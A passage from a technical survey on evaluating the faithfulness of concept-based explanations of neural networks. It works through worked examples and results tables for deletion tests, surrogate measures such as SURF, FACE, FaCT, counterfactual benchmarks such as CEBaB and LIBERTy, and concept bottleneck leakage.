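Here ℓ is the logit with all concepts, ℓ_keep is the logit with only the top k concepts, and ℓ_remove is the logit without those k. A good explanation has a low Suff@k and a high Comp@k.

Suppose a zebra logit of 4 consists of 3 from "striped", 1.5 from "hooves" and −0.5 from "grass". Keeping only "striped" gives 3 and removing it gives 1, so Suff@1 is 0.25 and Comp@1 is 0.75. Keeping only the top two concepts gives 4.5 and removing them gives −0.5, so Suff@2 is −0.125 and Comp@2 is 1.125. Scores below 0 or above 1 are therefore normal. The two scores sum to 1 for every k because the contributions add up to the logit. They are separate tests only if later layers combine the concepts nonlinearly. Zhu and Luo used a linear classifier, so their two scores contain the same information, apart from the effect of the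 classifier's constant term.

In one study, researchers trained a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of three vision models. Predictions from the top ten shared concepts agreed with those from the SAE's full dictionary of concepts in 62–88% of cases. When the researchers removed these ten concepts, agreement fell to 26–48%. A dictionary of random directions did worse. But the study compared these predictions with those from the full dictionary, not with those from the original activations. The dictionary explained only about 60% of the variance in those activations, and the test can't detect errors that come from the rest.

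Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, used matched random controls. Their model scores an image against a class by adding up the five largest concept contributions, and it is 81.7% accurate on ImageNet. The table shows its accuracy after they kept or removed concepts. They drew the random concepts from those that contributed positively to the prediction:

| Concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
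|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Removing any three active concepts caused a drop of 34 percentage points, about half of the 69-point drop from removing the top three. Without this control, a reader would credit the ranking with the whole 69-point drop. The design nearly guarantees the 81.7% result for keeping five concepts. The predicted class loses nothing because its score used only five concepts, while the other classes can only lose contributions.

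### Why deletion can mislead

Researchers have no standard way to delete a concept. In the earlier example, "striped" has the direction (1, 0), "hooves" has (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph with strengths 2 and 5 has the activation (5, 4). Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) removes exactly the stripes and leaves (3, 4). A common alternative is to set the activation's component along "striped" to zero, which leaves (0, 4). The exact formulas from that example then give a strength of 5 for "hooves" but −3 for "striped". If the zebra score is twice the strength of "striped", removing exactly the stripes lowers the score by 4 points, but setting the component to zero lowers it by 10.

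Published tests differ in where and how they delete concepts. According to Kumar and Ahuja, ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD (whose concepts are subspaces instead of single directions) fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero. For time series, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) considers zeros, a uniform assignment to all concepts, and the training average as replacements. Deletion methods also vary in work on pixel heatmaps. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the usual deletion score sets pixels to zero, while the matching insertion score starts from a blurred image and restores pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation because such scores are sensitive to the choice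 of perturbation.

Deletion also produces inputs or activations unlike any in the training data, and the network may behave unpredictably on them. A drop in accuracy then reflects both how important the concept is and how unusual the input is. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews attempts to solve this problem for pixel deletion. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, but the retrained network may use different evidence than the original did. ROAD instead fills in the gaps, because even the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Kumar and Ahuja also cite an attack that changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This hid the model's reliance on an undesirable feature from explanation methods that use such inputs.

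Even a clean deletion tests only how an explanation ranks the concepts, not how much it says each one matters. If an explanation gives "striped" an importance of 3 and "hooves" 1.5, changing these to 300 and 0.1 would not affect the order of deletion, so the test's result would be the same.

### Concepts that matter because they are absent

Deletion can't reveal the effect of a concept that the input doesn't contain. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(striped − 2 × brown coat). On a zebra photograph with stripes at strength 1 and no brown coat, its value is 1. Removing "striped" lowers this to 0, so the explanation "it detects stripes" passes the deletion test. But adding a brown coat at strength 0.4 to the original photograph would lower the value from 1 to 0.2. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence, meaning that adding the concept to the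 input lowers the neuron's activation. A neuron can encode an absence with only a negative connection to the concept and a positive input from elsewhere.

They tested how common this is in three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images with the highest activation and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patches came from image regions that gave that channel its lowest or highest activation, or were random. The mean activations were:

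| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for random patches. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16. In several examples, features of one dog breed activated a channel and features of a similar breed suppressed it, which is a sensible way to tell the breeds apart.

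A correction that overlooks the absence of a feature can leave a shortcut in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on data in which every benign picture, and no malignant one, contained a coloured patch. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". When they put patches on the malignant test pictures instead, the corrected network classified only 17% of them correctly, because it still used a *missing* patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised the figure to 43%. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

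Methods that look for concepts only in pictures of one class are likely to miss concepts that lower that class's score. For example, a brown coat may lower a network's zebra score, but zebra photographs rarely show brown coats. Testing the surrogate on brown horses can reveal the omission, because it will overestimate their zebra scores.

### Choosing a surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja discuss two older surrogates. The one used with ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the network's own last layer. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score uses a small neural network, trained for the purpose, to rebuild the activation from the concept strengths. It is

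completeness = (surrogate accuracy − chance) / (network accuracy − chance)

If the network is 90% accurate, the surrogate 70% and chance 1%, completeness is 69/89 ≈ 0.78.

A person who reads "striped 0.9, hooves 0.8" can't rebuild a 2,000-dimensional activation in their head, so these surrogates do much of the work that the explanation should do. They also ignore the importances, and the measures used with them consider only the predicted or the correct class. Kumar and Ahuja therefore propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which has no trained parts. For class i it predicts

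ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

where cᵢₖ is the strength of the class's k-th concept and αᵢₖ its importance. They add the last layer's constant term before comparing the result with the network's logits.

SURF includes two error measures, each averaged over inputs. The logit error is the mean absolute difference, across all classes, between the model's logits and those reproduced from the explanation. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 1.

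Suppose a network gives "zebra" and "horse" the logits (4, 1) and the surrogate gives them (3, 2.5). Both have "zebra" as the top class. The logit error is (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. The probabilities are (0.95, 0.05) for the network and (0.62, 0.38) for the surrogate, so the probability error is about 0.33. The surrogate is much less confident in "zebra" than the network is.

Each measure has a weakness that the other helps to correct. With 1,000 classes, a large error on the predicted class hardly changes the mean logit error. The logit error can also penalize a surrogate whose probabilities are exactly right. For example, surrogate logits of (6, 3) would give an error of 2. The probability error can be small even if the surrogate is wrong about every unlikely class.

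### Testing the measures with random explanations

A measure of faithfulness should give a random explanation a worse score than a perfect one. Kumar and Ahuja tested this on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 101 classes. For the perfect explanation, they used the last layer itself: each class has one concept, whose vector is the direction of the class's weights and whose importance is their length. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the vectors too. The first three columns of results show how often the surrogate chose the same class as the network:

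| Explanation | Completeness surrogate | ICE surrogate | SURF | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Fully random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The completeness surrogate did far better with the fully random explanation than with the perfect one. The surrogate's trained part has about a million parameters, so it can probably learn to decode the answer from random readings of the activation. The perfect explanation contains everything needed to compute the logits, so its score of 9.0% must come from poor training. With a different training loss, the surrogate scored about 6% for all three explanations. A high completeness score from a trained surrogate is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless random concepts score much lower.

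The ICE surrogate detected random vectors but not random importances. Even SURF's top-class agreement hardly changed with random importances, and only the two error measures revealed the problem (the logit error rose from 0 to 2.70). Top-class agreement is a poor measure when the network usually scores one class well above the others.

SURF scores perfectly in the first row by definition, because its formula has the same form as the last layer. Only the other two rows test how well it reproduces the model's output.

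### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven ways of discovering concepts, on the same ResNet-50 and with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds directions by a singular value decomposition, ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds its concepts in image segments. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the previous test:

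| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

CRAFT's explanations chose the right class 90.6% of the time, but their errors were about the same as those of random explanations. The SAE did best, although its average probability error of 0.195 is still large. It had 505 directions shared by all classes, with five active at a time, so users have to learn many more concepts than they see in any one explanation.

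The SAE's lead was less clear elsewhere. For 40 facial attributes, MCD matched 96.6% of the network's predictions and the SAE matched 81.9%. On a network that estimates age, the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own error is about five years. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the first comparison on two more networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The SAE again had the lowest errors, but it agreed with the network's top class only 62.4% of the time on VGG11, where ICE reached 93.7%, and 72.0% on InceptionV3, where MCD reached 89.1%.

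Kumar and Ahuja suggest two reasons for the large errors. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures badly, and the surrogate gets the other classes' scores wrong. Most also don't require the concepts to account for the logits. MCD does, but only by including a remainder that has no interpretation. Kumar and Ahuja left out this remainder because users never see it.

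#### How far SURF can be trusted

Part of CRAFT's error may come from mismatched units. Its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance, so multiplying them by concept strengths doesn't give a value on the logit scale. Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the last layer's weights, so those products are on the logit scale. SURF shows that people can't add up CRAFT's numbers to get the network's output, but CRAFT's users may only want a ranking. Fitting a single scale factor for each method before the comparison would show how much of the error remains.

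The limit of five concepts only partly explains the errors. ICE and CRAFT normally use 10 and 25 concepts respectively, but with more concepts, ICE, CRAFT, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, so the earlier claim that it is more faithful in general, which was based on a deletion test, needs qualifying.

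SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network's computation is linear. For a middle layer, no weighted sum of concepts would reproduce the output exactly, even if the concepts were perfect. One could instead fit a surrogate around a single input. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) does this for a model's concept scores and reports how well the surrogate predicts their shifts when the input changes. But any fitted surrogate may predict well just because it is flexible, so it also needs the test with random concepts.

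People can also follow rules that aren't weighted sums. "Zebra if striped *and* hooved" is easy to understand, but SURF would count it as unfaithful. A perfect SURF score doesn't make an explanation informative either. The perfect explanation in the randomisation test has a single concept for "zebra", the network's own zebra direction, so it amounts to "it's a zebra because it looks like a zebra". Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend using SURF together with a test of interpretability.

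### Training concepts to preserve the prediction

One remedy is to take the output into account when searching for concepts. ICE and CRAFT minimise only the error of reconstructing the activations as A ≈ UVᵀ, but even a small error can change the prediction. If the reconstruction is off by a vector of length 0.1, and this vector points along a class's weights, which have length 20, the logit changes by 2. *FACE* therefore adds a penalty:

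loss = ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p contains the class probabilities for the original activations and q those for the reconstructed ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is 0 only if p and q are equal. The kind of probability error used in SURF can't exceed √(KL/2).

The paper compared the methods with 25 concepts per class, on pictures that the network classified correctly. These are the results for ResNet-34:

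| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | *FACE* | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | *FACE* | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

On both datasets, ICE had the lowest reconstruction error but the highest divergence, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the concepts preserve the prediction. *FACE* had the lowest divergence, as expected, because its training minimises it. Its improvement over CRAFT was small on ImageNet, where the upper bound on the average probability error fell from 0.35 to 0.33, and larger on CelebA, where it fell from 0.23 to 0.10. With MobileNetV2, the divergence on ImageNet fell from 0.400 to 0.221. For pictures of trains, 40%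 of CRAFT's reconstructions kept the network's prediction, compared with 100% of *FACE*'s.

The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve as one removes concepts in order of importance. It provides more independent evidence because training doesn't optimise it directly, but it has the weaknesses described above. Another limitation of the divergence is that, like the ICE surrogate, it can't reveal wrong importances, because it compares predictions after reconstruction.

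On ImageNet and COCO, a penalty weight λ of 0.00001 was enough to improve the deletion and insertion scores, while values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced them. The penalty can also change what the concepts show. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while the one from *FACE* showed facial features. This may be a real discovery about the network. The paper includes no user study, so it's unclear whether people understand the concepts from *FACE* as well as those from CRAFT. So far, the method works only for convolutional networks.

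### Building the sum into the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove the need for a separate surrogate by changing the network. Their model, FaCT, has an SAE in the middle and passes only the SAE's reconstruction on to the later layers. Each of the layers is a B-cos layer, which has no constant terms and multiplies an ordinary weighted sum by a power of the cosine between the weights and the input. For any given input, the later layers therefore act as one weighted sum, and the logit is exactly

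ℓ = Σₖ (contribution of concept k)

Take, for example, one B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and concept strengths (4, 3), which multiplies its weighted sum by the first power of the cosine between the two. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.608, and each concept contributes 2.304. The effective weights for this input are 0.96 times the original ones. Without the first concept, the strengths are (0, 3), the cosine falls to 0.8, and the output is 1.92. Removing the concept therefore lowers the output by 2.688, more than its contribution of 2.304. The contributions add up exactly to the output for this input, but they don't give the exact effect of removing a concept.

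In deletion tests, removing concepts in order of their FaCT contributions lowered the logit and the accuracy much faster than removing them in order of the usual estimates of importance, Sobol indices and gradients, especially in earlier layers. In one middle layer, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Those concepts contribute to every decision, so they can't help explain why the network chose one class over another. FaCT's ranking was still better when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion.

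On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with B-cos networks without the SAE. In a study with 38 participants, people found its concepts much easier to interpret than the B-cos networks' individual channels. The researchers also measured consistency by comparing the parts of different images that activate a concept and subtracting the score of a random concept. In one layer of a DenseNet, channels scored 0.11 and FaCT's concepts scored 0.39.

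The exact sum also makes errors easier to trace. FaCT classified one basketball picture as volleyball, and the contributions showed that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both classes.

These guarantees apply only to FaCT, so someone who needs to explain an existing network would have to replace it with a FaCT model. They also cover only the complete list of contributions. FaCT's dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and up to 32 can be active at each position in the image. People will usually see only the few with the largest contributions. If the five concepts shown contribute 2.5 to a logit of 4, the shortened list leaves out more than a third of the logit, so it still needs a test of sufficiency.

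## Checking concept effects against counterfactual inputs

A surrogate can predict a network's output well from a concept the network doesn't use, if that concept usually accompanies one it does use. For example, "grass" may predict the zebra score even if removing the grass from a photograph would leave the score unchanged.

### Observed and causal effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

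effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over inputs x, and do(C = 1) means setting the concept to 1 instead of selecting inputs that already have it. Without the "do", the formula gives the observed difference between inputs with and without the concept.

Suppose a classifier's zebra score is 0.1 + 0.7 × striped + 0.1 × grass, where each concept is 0 or 1. Photographs from the savannah tend to show both, so stripes appear in 80% of the photographs with grass and 20% of those without. The average score is 0.1 + 0.56 + 0.1 = 0.76 with grass and 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.24 without, a difference of 0.52. But adding grass to a photograph and changing nothing else raises the score by only 0.1. The other 0.42 arises because stripes appear more often in photographs with grass. The savannah is a confounder, a common cause that makes the two concepts occur together.

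Goyal and colleagues showed this with a classifier that tells horizontal bars from vertical ones. They drew the bars themselves, so they could recolour each one and measure the true effect of colour. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect was 0.00, but the observed difference was 0.21 and the TCAV score was 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58, and the observed difference and the TCAV score were both 1.00.

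### The procedure

1. Write down which concepts cause which others.
2. Take an input and change one concept.
3. Let the change carry through to the concepts it causes, and keep everything else as it was.
4. Generate the new input, the counterfactual, and record how much the network's output changes.
5. Have the explanation method predict this change, and compare the two.

This check compares a concept's estimated effect with the change in the network's output, not with what would happen in the world. If the network relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should include the shortcut's effect.

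### Counterfactuals written by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews. Each edit changed the description of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and left the rest alone, for instance by describing the lobster as terrible instead of excellent. The edits expanded the dataset from 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five people checked each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

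Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier gave service more weight than people did. A faithful explanation of the classifier should therefore report the effect of service as 1.42.

None of the established explanation methods clearly beat a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better food, the baseline finds another review with good food and the same ratings for everything else, then compares the classifier's predictions for the two reviews.

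CEBaB's texts are short, and its four concepts don't cause one another. The editors also held the other three concepts fixed when they changed one, so the benchmark can't test effects that one concept has through another.

### Counterfactuals from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the editors with structural causal models. In these models, each concept has an equation that computes its value from its causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from the values. To create the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it with the same noise, and have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

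GPT-4o also receives a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template for the text's structure. The researchers keep both the same for the counterfactual and turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of words. Otherwise the counterfactual might differ from the first text in ways unrelated to the concept.

| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Causal structure | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
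| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | Seven concepts, including gender and department, affect the outcome | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | The disease causes seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Gender, race and age affect the applicant's quality only through other concepts, such as education | 998 |

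One of the published pairs shows how a change carries through. The original interview is with a male nurse in a psychiatric department. In the counterfactual, the nurse is a woman and works in intensive care, because the department depends on gender:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for this nurse, who is African American. If the noise is 0.7, for example, the formula gives 1.6 for the man, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and 1.1 for the woman, which rounds to 1 (intensive care).

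### Total and direct effects

The change in a classifier's prediction between these two interviews is the total effect of gender, which includes any effect gender has by changing the department. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when gender changes but the department stays the same.

The equation for violence contains the term 0.5 × (gender + department). Changing this nurse from a man to a woman therefore lowers the outcome by 1.0 before rounding, with 0.5 coming directly from gender and 0.5 through the department. The predictions of a classifier that had learned the equation would reflect both effects.

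An explanation should report the direct effect of gender if the question is whether a classifier treats a man and a woman with identical records differently, and the total effect if the question is how the prediction would differ had this nurse been a woman, including anything else that would have changed as a result. Gender has no direct effect on a CV-screening model that ignores every mention of it, but it can still have a total effect if the model uses education and the men in the data have more education.

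Total effects also can't be added up when concepts depend on each other. For this nurse, the total effect of gender is 1.0 and that of the department is 0.5, which sum to 1.5. But changing both lowers the outcome by only 1.0, because the total effect of gender already includes the 0.5 from the department. Concept effects can be added only if they are direct effects and don't interact.

CEBaB roughly measures direct effects, while LIBERTy measures total effects. A method designed to estimate one kind of effect may score badly on the benchmark for the other, even if it is right about the network.

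### Measuring size and order

Toker and colleagues score explanations in two ways. One score, the error distance, averages three measures of the gap between the predicted and actual changes in the class probabilities: one for direction, one for size and one for both. A perfect explanation has an error distance of 0.

Many methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers also introduced order-faithfulness. It takes two concept changes to the same text and checks, for each class, whether the explanation is right about which change raises that class's probability more. Suppose these are the changes in the probabilities of the three violence classes:

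| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of gender | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Actual effect of age | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Predicted effect of gender | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Predicted effect of age | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Subtracting the effect of age from the effect of gender gives actual differences of 0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, and predicted differences of 0.30, −0.40 and 0.10. Two of the three signs agree, so the order-faithfulness is 2/3. The explanation exaggerates every effect, but this doesn't change the score.

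*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that established measures for pixel and word explanations can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. It attributes such conflicts partly to different assumptions about what an explanation means. By that reasoning, error distance suits explanations that give the size of each concept's effect, and order-faithfulness suits those that only rank the concepts.

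### Eight methods on five models

Toker and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The explanation methods could learn from another 500 texts, which had no counterfactuals.

Five of the methods use matching. To estimate the effect of changing a nurse's gender to female, they find the three most similar interviews with women and compare the model's predictions. They differ in how they measure similarity. Another method has a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text. LEACE removes the linear trace of a concept from the activations instead of changing the input. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, only ranks concepts for a whole dataset, so it isn't in this table. The last five columns show the order-faithfulness for each model, averaged over the datasets:

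| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen | Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Matching, exact predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Matching, sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
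| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.41 | – | – |

Matching with a fine-tuned encoder was the best method for all five models, but part of its lead may come from the choice of encoder. The encoder is a DeBERTa trained to predict the same outcome, and the method did best by far at explaining the DeBERTa among the five models. For GPT-4o, its lead over the next method was only 0.02.

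The low scores for language-model edits here are surprising, because such edits had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits did well on CEBaB because they resemble what a human editor would write, whereas LIBERTy's counterfactuals follow the causal model. But Gemini had to guess how a change of gender affects a nurse's department in an invented world, because the prompt named the concepts that might need to change but didn't give the causal model's equations. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well such edits would estimate direct effects.

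The methods' rankings of concepts over a whole dataset showed a similar pattern. The fine-tuned matching method ordered 78–88% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset. ConceptSHAP, which the researchers combined with concept activation vectors, ordered 33–45% correctly, worse than the 50% expected from a random ranking.

### Sensitivity to demographic concepts

Counterfactual pairs can also show how strongly a model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so if these go from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the sensitivity is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The last row of the table shows the effect on the true outcome, computed from the causal model:

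| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Violence: department | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age | CV: certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
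| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them not to rely on such information. They tested only one proprietary model, GPT-4o from 2024. It responded weakly to gender and age when predicting violence, even though its prompt linked both to the risk. But its response to race was the strongest of the five models and exceeded the true effect.

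The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4o never trained on these datasets and so wouldn't be expected to reproduce their invented effects. It also responded weakly to certificates, which aren't demographic, and Llama hardly responded to anything in the interviews, including the department. Because these are total effects, GPT-4o's 0.21 for gender in CV screening may come from the accompanying change in education rather than from gender itself.

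### When the text changes too much

A counterfactual can mislead if the generator changes more than the intended concept. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points if the typo corrections were ignored.

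Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewritten versions. When GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel, the score remained −5.6, giving an estimated effect of 0, which is almost certainly right. This works if the generator makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and if the effect of those changes on the score simply adds to the concept's effect.

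Goyal and colleagues' results on images fit this idea. When they could not edit pictures directly, they trained an image generator and compared either an original picture with a generated one or two generated pictures with each other. Comparing two generated pictures gave an estimate closer to the true effect in seven of eight tests with bars and pasted objects. In one test, the true effect was 0.39, and the estimates were 0.44 from two generated pictures and 0.04 from an original and a generated one. They also recommend checking that the estimated effect is near 0 for a random label unrelated to the picture and large for the class itself.

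In LIBERTy, GPT-4o writes both texts, so its general habits should largely cancel out. Individual pairs can still differ in unintended ways. In one published pair of personal statements, only the applicant's socioeconomic status should change, from low to medium, but the second statement also mentions that she has led teams, which might well affect a screening model's output. Thirteen annotators rated the pairs' plausibility as counterfactuals at 4.4 out of 5 on average.

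The annotators also found that the interviews and forum posts expressed at least 97.9% of the intended concept values, but the personal statements expressed only 84.7%. If a text doesn't express a concept, changing that concept can't affect the prediction through the text, so the results for the personal statements may understate some effects.

### Who chooses the causal graph

The researchers decide which concepts cause which others, and some of their choices are crude. The education equation for CV screening codes race as a number from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian) and assigns more education to higher numbers. Toker and colleagues reply that the causal graph needn't match reality, because the benchmark measures how a model responds to the texts, regardless of how they were produced.

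This defence works for any single pair of texts, since the change in output is a fact about the model. It works less well for a concept's total effect, which also depends on the graph. If the graph had no arrow from gender to department, the counterfactual nurse would have stayed in psychiatry, and the measured effect of gender would have differed for the same model. Reports of a total effect should therefore include the graph used to compute it, and an analyst who is unsure about an arrow can compute the effect with and without it.

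Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to learn the graph from the model instead. They have a language model name the concepts that separate its predicted classes, rewrite texts to change one concept at a time, and label the results. They reject a rewritten text if more than one or two (depending on the setting) other concepts change. An algorithm then infers a graph from the accepted texts. On LIBERTy's disease data, three language models named similar symptoms but produced different graphs.

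To test the graphs, they predicted each model's diagnosis from the concepts whose arrows point to it in the graph. Accuracy was 63–67%, compared with 56–61% for other sets of concepts, so the graphs contain some information about the models but leave much unexplained. The same language model names the concepts, rewrites the texts and judges the results, so its mistakes in one step can affect the next.

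## Checking concept bottleneck models for leaked information

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from a list of concept values, but a value can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose the values for "black wings" are 0.97 for one bird and 0.62 for another. Both birds have black wings, so a reader will interpret the difference as one of confidence. But if values near 0.62 occur mainly for birds without a hooked bill, the part of the model that predicts the answer can use them to tell the bills apart. An explanation that credits the answer to black wings is then wrong, even though every concept is correct after rounding.

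Ordinary training does little to prevent leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else, so in the worst case the unit could encode the entire image. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode hints about spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly overwrites those hints.

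### Two kinds of leakage

Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's value for it, and Y the answer. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Uncertainty is measured as entropy, H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for something certain. The two kinds of leakage are

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

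The terms on the right are necessary because true concepts also carry information about each other and about the answer. For example, suppose that "black wings" and "hooked bill" occur independently, each in half of the pictures, and that a bird belongs to the target group if it has at least one of them:

| Black wings | Hooked bill | In the group | Model's value for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
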